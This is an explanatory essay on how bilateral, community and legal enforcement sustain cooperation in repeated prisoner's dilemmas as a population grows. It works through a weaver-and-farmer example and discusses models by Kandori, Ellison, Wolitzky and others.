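# Legal, Bilateral and Community Enforcement of Cooperation as Population Grows

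## The temptation to cheat and three ways to deter it

Trade, lending and joint work usually give someone a chance to cheat. A seller can ship worse goods than the buyer paid for, a borrower can keep the money, and a villager can draw water from a shared well without helping to repair it. People who expect this stay away, and deals that would have benefited both sides never happen. Enforcement, in the broad sense that economists use, means whatever deters the cheating. It can come from the victim, who stops dealing with the cheater. It can come from other people, who hear what happened and do the same. Or it can come from courts and police, whom the population pays to punish cheaters.

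Many writers since Thomas Hobbes have thought that large groups need specialised enforcers but small ones can manage without them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, note that most social scientists regard such enforcers as desirable and inevitable in societies with states, but that few have formally modelled what makes them work. Such models use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

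### A single deal

A weaver and a farmer meet once, to swap a closed bale of cloth for a closed sack of grain. Each can hand over full measure or a bale or sack padded with rubbish. Full measure costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver. The payoffs, with the weaver's first in each pair, are then:

| | Farmer is honest | Farmer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaver is honest** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
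| **Weaver cheats** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

All the numbers in this example are invented for illustration, and only their order matters. If the farmer is honest, the weaver gets 3 by cheating and 2 by being honest. If the farmer cheats, the weaver gets 0 by cheating and −1 by being honest. The weaver gets 1 more by cheating in both cases, and the same holds for the farmer. So both cheat and get 0, though each would get 2 if both were honest.

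Any game with this order of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two prisoners. Each gains by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. In a single deal, mutual cheating is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player could gain by changing their own choice alone.

The example of the bale and the sack is also an exchange game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates with two people who each own a cap and prefer the other's. In such games a player gains the same amount by cheating whether the partner is honest or not, which keeps the arithmetic simple but is a special case. Wolitzky's survey of the game theory, *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), describes models in which people know only their partner's own past actions. In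 those models, the prospects for cooperation depend on whether a player gains more by cheating an honest partner or by cheating a cheat. The two gains are equal in the example, so it lies exactly on the border between these cases.

The problem remains when one side moves first. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would profit from the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help in return, so he offers none, and both lose their harvests. Dixit (2004), in *Two-Tier Market Institutions*, points out that mutual cheating may also leave traders worse off than if they had never come to the market, in which case they stay away and the market thins or collapses. In the example, mutual cheating yields 0, the same as staying at home.

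### Repetition and patience

Deterrence depends on future consequences. If the weaver and the farmer will deal again, each can punish the other for cheating by cheating in a later deal, so a reputation for honesty with the other becomes valuable.

In theory, the threat of losing future deals fails to deter cheating if both sides know which deal is the last. Both will cheat in that deal because nothing follows it. Their behaviour in the deal before it therefore cannot affect the last one, so they cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. Real players often cooperate until near the end, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Most models avoid the problem by assuming there is always some chance of another deal.

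The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to a payoff one period later. In the example δ is 0.95, so a payoff of 2 next period is worth 1.90 today, and a payoff of 2 in every period from now on is worth 2 / (1 − 0.95) = 40. The discount factor can reflect impatience. It can also reflect the risk that the player leaves the game before the next period, as in *Non-Legal Sanctions*, Panther's (1998) survey of punishments outside the law. In that case δ is the chance that the player stays for another period, which Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, converts into an expected lifespan of 1 / (1 − δ), or 20 periods when δ is 0.95.

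How much patience a discount factor of 0.95 implies depends on the length of a period. Someone with this discount factor plans decades ahead if people deal once a year. If they deal every day, a payoff three months away is worth only about a hundredth of its face value.

Now suppose the weaver and the farmer meet in every period, and each follows a simple rule: be honest until someone cheats, and cheat for ever after. A weaver who cheats today gets 3 in place of 2, a gain of 1. From the next period on the weaver gets 0 in place of 2, and the present value of that loss is 2 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 38. Honesty wins easily. In general, the rule keeps both honest as long as

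gain from cheating once ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × loss in each later period.

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, this holds for any δ of at least 1/3. Below that, the players care too little about the future and cheat at once.

Cooperation is an equilibrium, then, when nobody can gain by departing from it, given what everyone else will do. The punishment must also be an equilibrium, since a threat that people would not want to carry out deters no one who recognizes this. In the fixed pair the threat is credible, because once each expects the other to cheat, cheating is the best reply. Cooperation of this sort is self-enforcing, meaning it needs no outside enforcer.

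Even when cooperation is an equilibrium, people may not cooperate. If everybody expects everybody else to cheat in every period, cheating is everyone's best choice, so universal cheating is also an equilibrium, at any δ. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many laboratory experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Subjects cooperated more often where theory allows cooperation as an equilibrium, but even there cooperation was not guaranteed. When a model implies that cooperation "can be sustained" in a population of a given size, it is safest to treat this as an upper limit on what people will achieve.

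### Meeting strangers

To include population size, the models use random matching instead of a fixed pair. In every period, N people (an even number) form random pairs, with each person equally likely to meet any of the other N − 1, and each pair makes one deal. At the end of the period, both partners know how their deal went. In the basic version, they learn nothing about other deals.

The chance of drawing any particular person is 1 / (N − 1), so the average wait to meet them is N − 1 periods, or 9 periods in a population of 10 and 99 in a population of 100. How much this wait matters depends on the horizon that δ allows. Suppose dealings have a 0.95 chance of continuing from each period to the next. Two people who have just traded then have a 68 per cent chance of trading again if N is 10, 16 per cent if N is 100, and under 2 per cent if N is 1,000. Wolitzky summarises this comparison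 between wait and horizon with the product (1 − δ)N. The larger it is, the less often each pair meets relative to its patience, and when it is very large, a person may trade every period and still hardly ever meet the same partner twice.

Models differ on whether people can recognise someone they have met before, as they can in most real settings. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, studies a population whose members cannot tell one another apart, so a victim could not identify the cheater even if they met again.

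Dixit makes the deliberately harsh assumption that traders are matched so randomly that no pair has a continuing relationship. He concedes that real traders seek out lasting partners because this solves their dilemma easily, but he leaves such partners out to isolate dealings with strangers, where traders most need some other safeguard.

### Who learns, who punishes, who pays

Suppose the farmer cheats the weaver in one of these meetings. Every system of deterrence has to determine who finds out, who responds, and who bears the expense. Panther classifies punishments similarly, distinguishing control by the injured party from control by third parties, and ordinary members of society from specialised enforcers.

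| | Who learns of the cheating | Who punishes, and how | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bilateral enforcement** | The victim | The victim, by refusing to cooperate with the cheater again | The victim, through lost deals with that partner |
| **Community enforcement** | The victim and, sooner or later, others | People other than the victim, by withholding cooperation | Those who gather and pass on news, and those who forgo deals |
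| **Legal enforcement** | A court, police force or similar body | Specialised enforcers, with fines, imprisonment or other coercion | The whole population, or those who use the system |

Bilateral enforcement applies the fixed pair's arrangement in a larger population. If a farmer cheats a weaver, the weaver will not trust that farmer again, but everyone else behaves as before. The victim only has to remember who cheated, so this arrangement needs no messengers or officials.

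Under community enforcement, the farmer also loses the custom of people he never harmed. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gave the idea its standard formal treatment, in which people change partners over time and cheating one partner brings sanctions from others. On eBay, for example, a buyer who receives shoddy goods leaves a bad rating, and later buyers go elsewhere. The weakness is that those later buyers may be giving up a good bargain. Dixit calls such punishment a public good, since everyone benefits when cheats are punished but each person would rather leave the work to others. He also cites experiments in which people punished antisocial behaviour at considerable cost to themselves, and infers that information is often the harder problem, because someone must discover the cheating, verify it, spread the news and keep it on record for as long as the punishment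 lasts.

Under legal enforcement, specialists punish cheats. The farmer's other customers need not know about the padded sack, and they can go on buying from him after he has paid his fine. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, enforcers give up something of their own each time they punish someone, and they give up more when the punishment is harsher. Courts and police also need money when nobody is cheating, because the threat of punishment must already be in place to deter people.

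The three categories overlap. In the diamond trade, arbitration tribunals decide disputes much as courts do, but if a dealer ignores a ruling, trading clubs around the world display his name and photograph, and other dealers then shun him. This is community enforcement because the other dealers do the punishing, even though a central body spreads the news. A state court may also only announce who was at fault and leave the punishment to the neighbours. Conscience falls outside all three categories. People who feel bad about cheating need less deterrence, but the basic models leave out such feelings to find what enforcement can achieve among purely self-interested people.

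### What grows when a population grows

"Population growth" can mean at least five different changes, and they do not all affect cooperation in the same direction.

A larger population offers more possible partners, and a newcomer may have goods or skills that nobody in the old group could offer. Dixit describes the Maghribi traders, a Jewish merchant community in the medieval Mediterranean, who rarely employed agents from outside the community, although doing so would have been very profitable if cheating had been under control. The running example leaves this benefit out. Whether the population is ten or ten million, everyone makes one deal per period, worth 2 to each side if both are honest. This isolates the problem of enforcement but understates what a large society gains by solving it.

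As a population grows, repeat meetings may become rarer. Under random matching they must, but a city can grow tenfold while its residents keep buying bread from the same baker. Bilateral enforcement depends on how often the same two people meet, which population size alone does not determine.

As a community grows, news may travel more slowly or cost more to send. Maghribi merchants wrote to one another individually, so warning the whole community took more letters as it grew. Electronic communication has removed most of that burden, but it does not ensure that the news is accurate. Dixit reports that eBay had to adopt more formal methods against fraud as its membership grew.

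Population growth can also increase social distance. New members may speak another language, follow other customs or have no friends in common with the old ones, which makes their conduct harder to judge. Dixit represents this by placing traders around a circle, where the space between two of them can stand for social, cultural or economic difference. The population can grow by making the circle longer or by placing traders closer together, but only a longer circle puts some traders further from whoever is monitoring them.

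Lastly, a larger population spreads fixed costs over more people. If the number of taxpayers doubles, each pays half as much for a courthouse. More people will probably also bring more disputes, so each taxpayer pays less for the building and the statute book but may not pay less for the judges' time.

A model's result can depend on which of these it varies. Suppose everybody sees every deal at once and at no cost. Wolitzky shows that the patience needed for cooperation then does not depend on N. In the example, the threshold of 1/3 for a fixed pair would also hold for a nation, because a cheat would lose the same 2 per period whoever the next partner was. So if cooperation is harder in large groups, the reason must be something that tends to come with size, such as rarer meetings or poorer information, rather than size itself.

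The best system at each N is the one that leaves people best off after they pay for it, measured in the example by the average payoff per person per period. Universal cheating yields 0. A system that keeps everyone honest yields 2 minus its per-capita enforcement cost, which is its total cost divided by the number of people it covers. Legal enforcement is therefore better than no enforcement if it deters all cheating for less than 2 per person. To be the best system, it must also yield more than bilateral or community enforcement would at the same N. If either of those can keep everyone honest at no cost, even inexpensive legal enforcement is worse.

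## Punishment by the victim alone

Suppose that N people meet at random, that everyone remembers who has cheated them, and that nobody learns about other people's deals. Each person applies the fixed pair's rule, honesty until someone cheats, to each partner separately. A weaver who pads the bale gains 1 today. The weaver loses by it only on meeting the same farmer again, which happens with probability 1/(N − 1) in each later period. Each of those meetings yields 0 in place of 2, so the expected loss per period is 2/(N − 1), and honesty pays as long as

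1 ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × 2 / (N − 1).

When δ is 0.95, δ/(1 − δ) is 19, so N − 1 can be at most 38 and N at most 39. Random pairing needs an even number of people, so the largest population that meets both conditions is 38. A person this patient can expect the equivalent of 19 more deals, spread evenly over N − 1 partners. A lost deal takes away twice what cheating gains, so the threat works only if a cheat gives up the equivalent of at least half a deal with the victim, and in a population of 39 the loss is exactly half a deal.

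For other payoffs, the limit is

N − 1 ≤ (loss per later meeting / gain from cheating) × δ / (1 − δ).

The table shows how the limit changes if the goods are still worth 3 to the receiver but full measure costs the giver more or less than 1. A higher cost lowers the limit because it makes cheating more tempting and reduces the profit from the honest deals that a cheat would lose.

| Cost of full measure (gain from cheating) | Loss per later meeting | Largest N at δ = 0.9 | Largest N at δ = 0.95 | Largest N at δ = 0.99 |
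|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 46 | 96 | 496 |
| 1 | 2 | 19 | 39 | 199 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Patience lets larger populations cooperate, roughly in proportion to the number of periods a person expects to stay. With the original payoffs, cooperation in a town of 10,000 would require people to expect to stay for about 5,000 periods, or nearly 14 years at one deal a day. In a city of a million, they would have to expect to stay for more than 1,300 years.

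Under random matching, every pair meets equally often, so once N passes the limit, cheating becomes the better choice in every pair at once. If some pairs meet more often than others, applying the same calculation to a single pair shows that two people can trust each other if they meet on average at least once every 38 periods.

### Choosing partners from a network

In *Legal Institutions and Informal Networks*, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2006) let people choose whom to deal with, which gives them a reason to want many partners. Each round, one randomly selected member of a society of W people chooses a trading partner, so each person's probability of being the chooser, ε, is 1/W. The chooser sees the value of a trade with each of the n partners in their network and picks the most valuable. These values are drawn at random between 0 and 1 each round. The two traders then play a prisoner's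 dilemma. If both are honest, each gets the value of the trade. Someone who cheats an honest partner gets an extra b, and the victim makes a loss. As before, the victim never cooperates with the cheat again and nobody else finds out.

The best of n such trades is worth n/(n + 1) on average. That is 0.5 with one partner, 0.9 with nine and 0.99 with 99, so each extra partner adds less than the one before.

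A person who cheats loses one partner, and this costs them in two kinds of round:

- When the cheat is the chooser, there are only n − 1 partners to choose from. The average best trade falls from n/(n + 1) to (n − 1)/n, a drop of 1/(n(n + 1)).
- When the victim is the chooser, the cheat would have had a 1/n chance of a trade worth n/(n + 1) on average, and now has none. This costs 1/(n + 1).

Each kind of round comes up with probability ε, and the two losses add up to ε/n per round. The second is n times as large as the first, so a cheat suffers mainly because the victim stops choosing them. Honesty pays if b is no larger than the present value of the loss, δ/(1 − δ) × ε/n, which means that

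n ≤ εδ / (b(1 − δ)).

The largest sustainable number of partners is the integer part of the right-hand side. It is also the best number, because more partners mean better trades as long as everyone stays honest.

In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's example, W is 1,000, δ is 0.85 and b is 0.0001. The formula gives 0.001 × 0.85 / (0.0001 × 0.15) = 56.7, so each person can have 56 partners. With 56, cheating costs 0.000101 in future trade, slightly more than the 0.0001 it gains. With 57 it costs 0.000099, and everyone cheats. At a δ of 0.75 the formula gives 30 partners, and at 0.95 it gives 190. (Their table lists 29 and 189, apparently because honesty and cheating pay exactly the same at 30 and 190.)

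The temptation in this example is tiny, about a ten-thousandth of the value of a typical trade. It was set this low because each person trades in only one round out of 500. With a δ of 0.85, people look less than seven rounds ahead on average, so hardly anyone expects to trade again, and people stay honest only if the temptation is negligible. The figure of 56 partners illustrates the formula and is not an estimate of how many people a real trader can trust.

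Since ε is 1/W, the limit in the model also shrinks as society grows, to 28 partners when W is 2,000 and 5 when it is 10,000. This happens only because the model has one trade per round in the whole society, so doubling the population halves how often each person trades. If there were instead one chooser for every 1,000 people, ε would stay at 0.001 and the limit at 56 in a society of any size.

Growth would then leave each person's circle unchanged but make it a smaller share of the population. This matters little in the model, because the best of 56 trades is already worth 0.98 on average and no trade is worth more than 1. Someone who needs a rare skill that none of their 56 partners has would lose far more. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson later add contracts that people can pay to have enforced, so that they can trade with outsiders who have such skills.

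### Staying with one partner and starting small

People can also keep the victim's threat strong by dealing with the same partner every time. In the running example, a δ of 1/3 is then enough, however large the population. But in a large population, the farmer can pad the sack, leave the weaver, and find a new partner who doesn't know about the cheating.

In *Voluntarily Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2005) study this problem in a very large population. After each deal, both partners decide whether to stay together. Anyone who leaves, or whose partner dies, immediately draws a new partner, and newly matched people know nothing of each other's past. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara prove that universal honesty from the first meeting cannot be an equilibrium. With the payoffs of the running example, a person who cheated and moved on in every period would get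 3 each time while honest people got 2, so cheating would be the better choice however patient that person was.

Honesty becomes possible if every new relationship starts badly. In their solution, new partners spend one or more "trust-building" periods in which both cheat but neither leaves. After that both are honest, and either walks out if the other cheats. A cheat can still find someone new, but has to go through the trust-building again. If δ is each person's chance of surviving to the next period, one period of trust-building is enough when

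1 ≤ δ² × 2.

The 2 is the payoff from the honest deal that the cheat misses in the next period, and δ² is the chance that both partners would have survived to make it. If the partner had died, the cheat would have had to start again anyway. At a δ of 0.95 the right-hand side is 1.805, so the condition holds easily. It fails when δ is below 0.71. Two periods of trust-building are enough for δ down to about 0.61, and below 0.58 no number of periods is enough.

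This deterrent lowers everyone's payoff, including that of people who never cheat, because they too must start again when a partner dies. With one period of trust-building and a δ of 0.95, the average payoff is 1.805 per period instead of 2, but the deterrent sustains honest dealing in a population far larger than 39.

A smaller loss at the start would also deter cheating. *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (Ghosh and Ray, 2023) calculates the smallest loss a new relationship must impose to do this when deals can be of any size. For the weaver and the farmer, the result implies a first deal of a little under half size and full-size deals after that, which roughly halves what they lose while building trust. Difficulty in finding a new partner can also deter cheating. By Ghosh and Ray's formula, the weaver and the farmer could deal at full size from the start if a person looking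 for a partner had just over a 35 per cent chance of failing to find one in any period. If a larger population makes partners easier to find, it weakens this deterrent.

Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, describes the poor start as a bond that people post to enter a relationship, and points out a weakness. Two people who have just met would both be better off skipping the bond, and could do so safely as long as everyone else still demanded one, since a cheat would have to post another with the next partner. But every new pair is in the same position, and if they all skip it, a cheat again loses nothing by moving to a new partner.

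Kranton finds that pairs lose this incentive if they are unsure enough about how much a new partner cares about the future. Ghosh and Ray (1996) reach a similar conclusion for a population where some people are short-sighted and always cheat. A patient person who meets a stranger then has a selfish reason to risk little at first. Because patient partners are scarce, a proven one is also worth keeping.

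Cooperation can therefore depend on having enough untrustworthy people around. In their later paper, Ghosh and Ray prove that the arrangement works only if the share of patient people among those looking for partners is below some threshold. If every deal is all or nothing, that share can be at most two-thirds in the running example. Above that, a patient person would do better by cheating a new stranger in every period, earning 3 whenever the stranger was honest, than by staying with an honest partner and earning 2 each period.

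Some real traders start small. Ghosh and Ray cite a 1990 study by Aleem of credit in Pakistan's Chambar district, the source of the term "testing loan" for a lender's first, cautious loan to a new client. They also cite studies from Thailand, Vietnam and Madagascar in which terms improved as a relationship went on. In another study they cite, Kenyan rose exporters whose supply was disrupted by political violence cut deliveries less to clients they had served for longer. These findings fit the theory, but a lender who only wanted to learn whether a client could repay would also start with a small loan, so the pattern alone does not show that starting small deters cheating.

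### Missed opportunities

Staying with one partner also means passing up better deals with others. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, a person with one partner gets 0.5 from an average trade and a person with 56 partners gets 0.98.

Kranton (1996), in *Reciprocal Exchange*, examines this cost with a model in which people choose between a lasting partner and a market. Everyone makes one good and wants different goods at different times. Partners who supply each other don't have to search, but each can consume only what the other makes. In the market, people buy from strangers for cash, so they can get any good but have to look for a seller.

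A cheat who loses a partner can also turn to the market. Kranton proves that when a larger share of people use the market, partners can expect less help from each other, because sellers are easier to find and losing a partner matters less. Partners then help only when the burden is small, and if people need varied enough goods, the market can become so large that partners stop helping altogether. In this model, population growth weakens partnerships only if it raises the share of people who trade in the market.

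Personal exchange also weakens the market. When some people deal only with a partner, the rest have more trouble finding buyers and sellers, which gives them a reason to keep partners of their own. Personal exchange can therefore persist even when everyone would be better off in a market. Kranton suggests Cairo as an example, where people use connections to get goods, jobs and housing because these are hard to get otherwise, and they are hard to get partly because so many people use connections.

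A large market can also destroy partnerships that served people better. The !Kung of southern Africa gave up reciprocal exchange after they encountered Botswana's market economy. Kranton gives two possible reasons: the market softened the punishment for letting a partner down, and people could buy goods there that no partner could supply. It is unclear which mattered more.

People would lose less by changing partners if newcomers could bring some evidence of how they had behaved before. In the model of *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, people who have completed the trust-building stage can give their partner a letter to show the next partner. Nobody can verify the letter's contents, but having a letter is enough to shorten the trust-building period in the new relationship.

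## Punishment by the wider community

With a δ of 0.95, refusal by the victim alone deters cheating only in populations of up to 39. If everyone else refused too, the cheat would lose 38 in future deals instead of 38/(N − 1). The share of that loss a cheat can expect depends on what other people know and whether they have a reason to act on it.

### Contagion

People can punish cheating on one another's behalf even if they know only what happened in their own deals. Kandori showed this for a population whose members are honest until someone cheats in one of their own deals, and cheat everyone from then on. They don't need to recognise the original cheat.

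Suppose the weaver pads a bale. In the next period, the weaver and the farmer who received it both cheat their new partners, who then become cheats too, making four. The number roughly doubles each period until cheats start to meet each other. Those meetings create no new cheats, so the spread slows, but eventually everyone cheats and the weaver has no honest partners left to exploit.

Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, reduce the weaver's decision to a single number, the rate at which a cheat can expect to meet honest partners, with later meetings counting for less. In the running example, the weaver gains from starting to cheat only if 3 times this rate is more than 2, which means the rate must be above 2/3. The table gives approximate results for a δ of 0.95.

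| Population | Periods until half the population cheats | Present value of starting to cheat | Present value of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 29 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 38 | 40 |
| 10,000,000 | 23 | 41 | 40 |

Because the number of cheats doubles each period, a tenfold larger population delays the collapse by only three or four periods. The population can exceed three million before cheating becomes the better choice, whereas the limit under bilateral enforcement is 39. When δ is 0.9, the limits are about 2,000 under contagion and 19 under bilateral enforcement. Wolitzky explains that, in general, bilateral enforcement works when (1 − δ)N is small, whereas contagion works as long as (1 − δ) log N is small.

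These limits assume that victims really would go on to cheat others.

### Would victims spread it?

A farmer who has just received a padded bale can infer that almost everyone else is still honest. Cheating the next partner gains him 1 but hastens the collapse of a market from which he still profits. In a population of 100 with a δ of 0.99, cheating in that one period brings the collapse forward by about 0.4 of a period, which loses him about 1.2, so he would do better to stay honest for now. If victims reason this way, the threat of contagion is not credible. Greater patience makes the problem worse because a more patient farmer cares more about the trade he would destroy.

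Kandori's solution applies when people lose so much by being honest with a cheat that victims dare not risk it. Camera and Gioffré calculate that victims will spread the contagion at any level of patience if this loss is at least N − 2 times the value of an honest deal. For 100 people in the running example, that threshold is 196, while the actual loss is 1. A smaller loss can be enough at a particular δ, but Pei (2023) notes in *Lecture 16* that the loss Kandori's result requires becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

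Ellison, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, makes the punishment milder instead. After each period everyone sees the result of a random draw, which sometimes triggers an amnesty and returns the whole population to honesty. Amnesties weaken the deterrent against starting a contagion, but they also give victims less reason to hold back from spreading one, since the market may recover anyway. Ellison proves that honest people can be deterred from starting a contagion while victims remain willing to spread it. One extra cheat does less damage when there are already several, so if the chance of an amnesty leaves an honest person indifferent about starting a contagion, a victim who knows that one has started will prefer to spread it. With 100 people and a δ of 0.99, this takes an amnesty about once every six periods.

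Very patient people can manage without the draw. They can split the periods into, say, ten separate games, each played every tenth period, and respond to cheating only within the game where it happened. The rounds of each game are then further apart, so players discount its future payoffs more heavily and have less reason to protect future cooperation in it.

Contagion is harder to arrange between buyers and sellers. Someone who buys shoddy goods will expect the next seller to be honest, and gains nothing by refusing to buy from that seller. Pei describes a solution by Deb and González-Díaz, in which buyers do not react to cheating during a long opening phase. After that phase, a buyer who has seen cheating can believe that it began long ago and that many others have seen it too, so refusing to buy makes sense. Real traders seem unlikely to coordinate on such a scheme.

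### Mistakes and people who always cheat

Under Kandori's rule, one sack padded by accident eventually ruins trade for everyone. If each person makes this mistake once in 10,000 deals, a population of 100 will average one every 100 periods, but one of 10,000 will average one every period. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this danger to accounts of how small transgressions could start major feuds in societies with weak states, such as Lewis's study of Somalia.

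With amnesties, cooperation can recover. Ellison shows that his version stays nearly efficient when mistakes are rare and independent. Wolitzky points out that this result holds for a fixed population as mistakes become ever rarer, but not if the population grows while each person's error rate stays the same.

Amnesties don't help against people who always cheat, because these people restart the contagion after each one. Ellison recognised that a single "crazy" player would stop contagion from sustaining cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove more generally, in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, that if each person in a large anonymous population has a small, independent chance of being someone who always cheats, no strategy can sustain much cooperation, however patient the others are.

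In a town of 10,000 where each person has a 1 per cent chance of being an incorrigible cheat, there will be about 100 such cheats, but there could easily be 90 or 110, and no exact number has more than about a 4 per cent chance. If an ordinary person decides to cheat in every deal, the town looks just as it would with one more incorrigible cheat, which was almost as likely to begin with. Other people's behaviour can hardly depend on the difference, so the new cheat suffers little, while gaining 1 in every deal where they would otherwise have been honest. Ordinary people will therefore choose not to cheat in every deal only if the total gain from doing so is small, which means that they must seldom be honest anyway. With the payoffs of the running example, Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound implies that they are honest in at most about a fifth of their deals in this town, and at most 2 per cent in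 a city of a million.

The argument depends on nobody knowing the number of incorrigible cheats. If everyone knew that there were exactly 100, a 101st would stand out. The argument also depends on the community being large and anonymous. In an earlier version of the paper, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) suggest that communities might escape the problem by splitting into smaller groups, though they would lose some gains from trade.

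### Recognition, gossip and inspection

Most people can recognise someone who has cheated them, which makes bilateral enforcement possible despite a few incorrigible cheats. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, prove that punishment by the wider community cannot extend cooperation further if people learn only from their own deals. In Wolitzky's summary, cooperation collapses when (1 − δ)N is large, which is also when bilateral enforcement fails.

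Community punishment is hard to sustain in a large population because people have too little information. From each deal, a person learns only whether one partner was honest. The number of observations needed to keep track of N people grows in proportion to N, and at one observation per period, collecting them takes so long that punishment comes too late to deter cheating. Adding a fixed number of observations per period, such as reports on ten randomly chosen people, does not change this result.

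With gossip, two people who meet can tell each other what they think of everybody else, so the amount of information in a conversation grows with the population. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that gossip makes cooperation possible when (1 − δ) log N is small, which is roughly the condition that contagion requires, and that it does so even if some people always cheat. In the running example, suppose everyone passes on warnings truthfully and refuses to deal with the people they have been warned about. If the weaver cheats in every period, the number of people who know roughly doubles each period, as the number of cheats did under contagion. The population limit is again more than three million people, but only the weaver suffers, unlike under contagion.

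However, people may have reasons not to report what they know. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite work by Lippert and Spagnolo and by Ali and Miller showing that contagion and permanent exclusion discourage reporting, which favours temporary exclusion. Reporting can also invite revenge. Wolitzky describes evidence from eBay in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers often rated a buyer soon after the buyer had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers, probably because of such retaliation.

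Inspections are another source of information. Suppose an inspector checks K randomly chosen people each period and announces the results, and everyone refuses to deal with anyone caught cheating. A cheat then loses 38 with probability K/N, so honesty is the better choice if K is at least N/38. A town of 1,000 would need 27 inspections per period and a city of a million about 26,300. Wolitzky reports a general theorem, also with Sugaya, that is consistent with this. When individual conduct is observed with some error, no scheme of rewards and punishments can do much if the number of bits of information per person is too small relative to how heavily people discount the future.

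How hard it is to meet this condition depends on what people can observe. Each trader's honesty can be observed in their own deals, so a larger population generates more observations. The state of a shared well, however, shows only the villagers' combined effort, and a single reading gives less information about each villager as the village grows. Punishing the whole village whenever the well is in poor repair works even worse, because it succeeds only if patience rises almost exponentially with the size of the group.

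Rewards for individuals may also fail in large groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, show that if some people never contribute to a public good, a large population cannot provide it voluntarily, even when money can be paid specifically to contributors. The group can provide the good only if it can act directly against non-contributors.

### Public news

Now suppose that cheating sometimes becomes public at once. After the weaver pads a bale, everyone hears about it with probability q(N) and refuses to deal with the weaver from then on. Otherwise only the victim knows. Leaving aside the victim's own refusal, the expected loss is 38q(N), so honesty pays as long as

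1 ≤ 38 × q(N).

The chance of exposure must be at least 1/38, or 2.6 per cent. If news gets out less often in larger populations, this sets a limit on size. For illustration, let

q(N) = exp(−N/200).

| Population | Chance that cheating becomes public | Expected loss from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 29.6 |
| 200 | 37% | 14.0 |
| 500 | 8.2% | 3.1 |
| 727 | 2.6% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.3 |

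The largest population in which people do better by being honest is 200 × ln 38, or 727. Including the victim's own refusal raises this only to 737. Greater patience also helps little. A δ of 0.99 makes the loss from exposure about five times as large but raises the limit only to 1,057, because the chance of exposure falls exponentially as the population grows. Better communication helps more. Replacing 200 with 400 in the formula doubles the limit to 1,455.

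Writers who say that community enforcement must fail in large groups often assume something like this formula. The limit of 727 comes entirely from the assumption that news fades as the population grows. If the chance of exposure were 10 per cent in a population of any size, the expected loss would be 3.8 and there would be no limit. With perfect news, the expected loss would be 38. News may also fade with distance rather than population size, as in Dixit's model of traders around a circle.

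### What outsiders add to the victim's punishment

Public news matters so much here because the weaver deals with one partner at a time. Cheating one partner gains him 1, but exposure puts every later deal at risk. If he dealt with all his partners at once, the threat of punishment by outsiders might not deter him any further.

Wolitzky explains why, using a theorem that Bernheim and Whinston first proved for companies competing in several markets. Suppose the weaver deals with ten farmers in every period, on identical terms, and everyone sees everything. If cheating one farmer would end all ten relationships, he might as well cheat all ten. He then gains 10 and loses 20 in each later period. The ratio of gain to loss is the same as with a single farmer, so he still needs a δ of at least 1/3 to stay honest.

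Bendor and Mookherjee, in *Norms, third-party sanctions, and cooperation* (1990), studied when outsiders' sanctions improve on bilateral ones. An important case is asymmetry between relationships. Suppose everyone has two partners and a δ of 0.5, so that losing 1 in every later period has a present value of 1. Cooperating with one partner costs 0.5, so cheating gains 0.5 and forfeits 2.5. Cooperating with the other costs 2, so cheating gains 2 and forfeits only 1. Under bilateral enforcement the second relationship fails. But if cheating either partner means losing both, the most a person can gain is 2.5, by cheating both, and this forfeits 3.5, so both relationships survive. The first relationship had more deterrence than it needed, and the outsider's threat uses the surplus to deter cheating in the second.

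### Why bystanders refuse to deal

A bystander whom the weaver has never harmed may have no obvious reason to punish him. Legal scholars have called this the third-party enforcement problem. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2003), in *Norms, Repeated Games, and the Role of Law*, argue that it arises because those scholars concentrate on tit-for-tat, the strategy of doing whatever one's partner did last time. They recommend "def-for-dev", short for "defect for deviate". Under this rule, people cheat anyone who has broken the rule and are honest with everyone else. A bystander who deals honestly with a rule-breaker has broken the rule too, so others will cheat him in turn.

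In the running example, this is easy to enforce. An outcast expects others to cheat him, so he cheats them, and a bystander who was honest with him would get −1 instead of 0. Enforcement is harder when an outcast can offer a trustworthy deal, for instance by delivering good cloth in advance. Suppose a bystander would get 2 from the deal, and that news of it spreads with probability q(N), as news of cheating does. Refusing is then better only if 38q(N) is at least 2, which requires a population of no more than 588. In a population of 700, the threat of becoming an outcast would deter cheating if people believed it, but it would not be credible because people would trade with outcasts on such terms.

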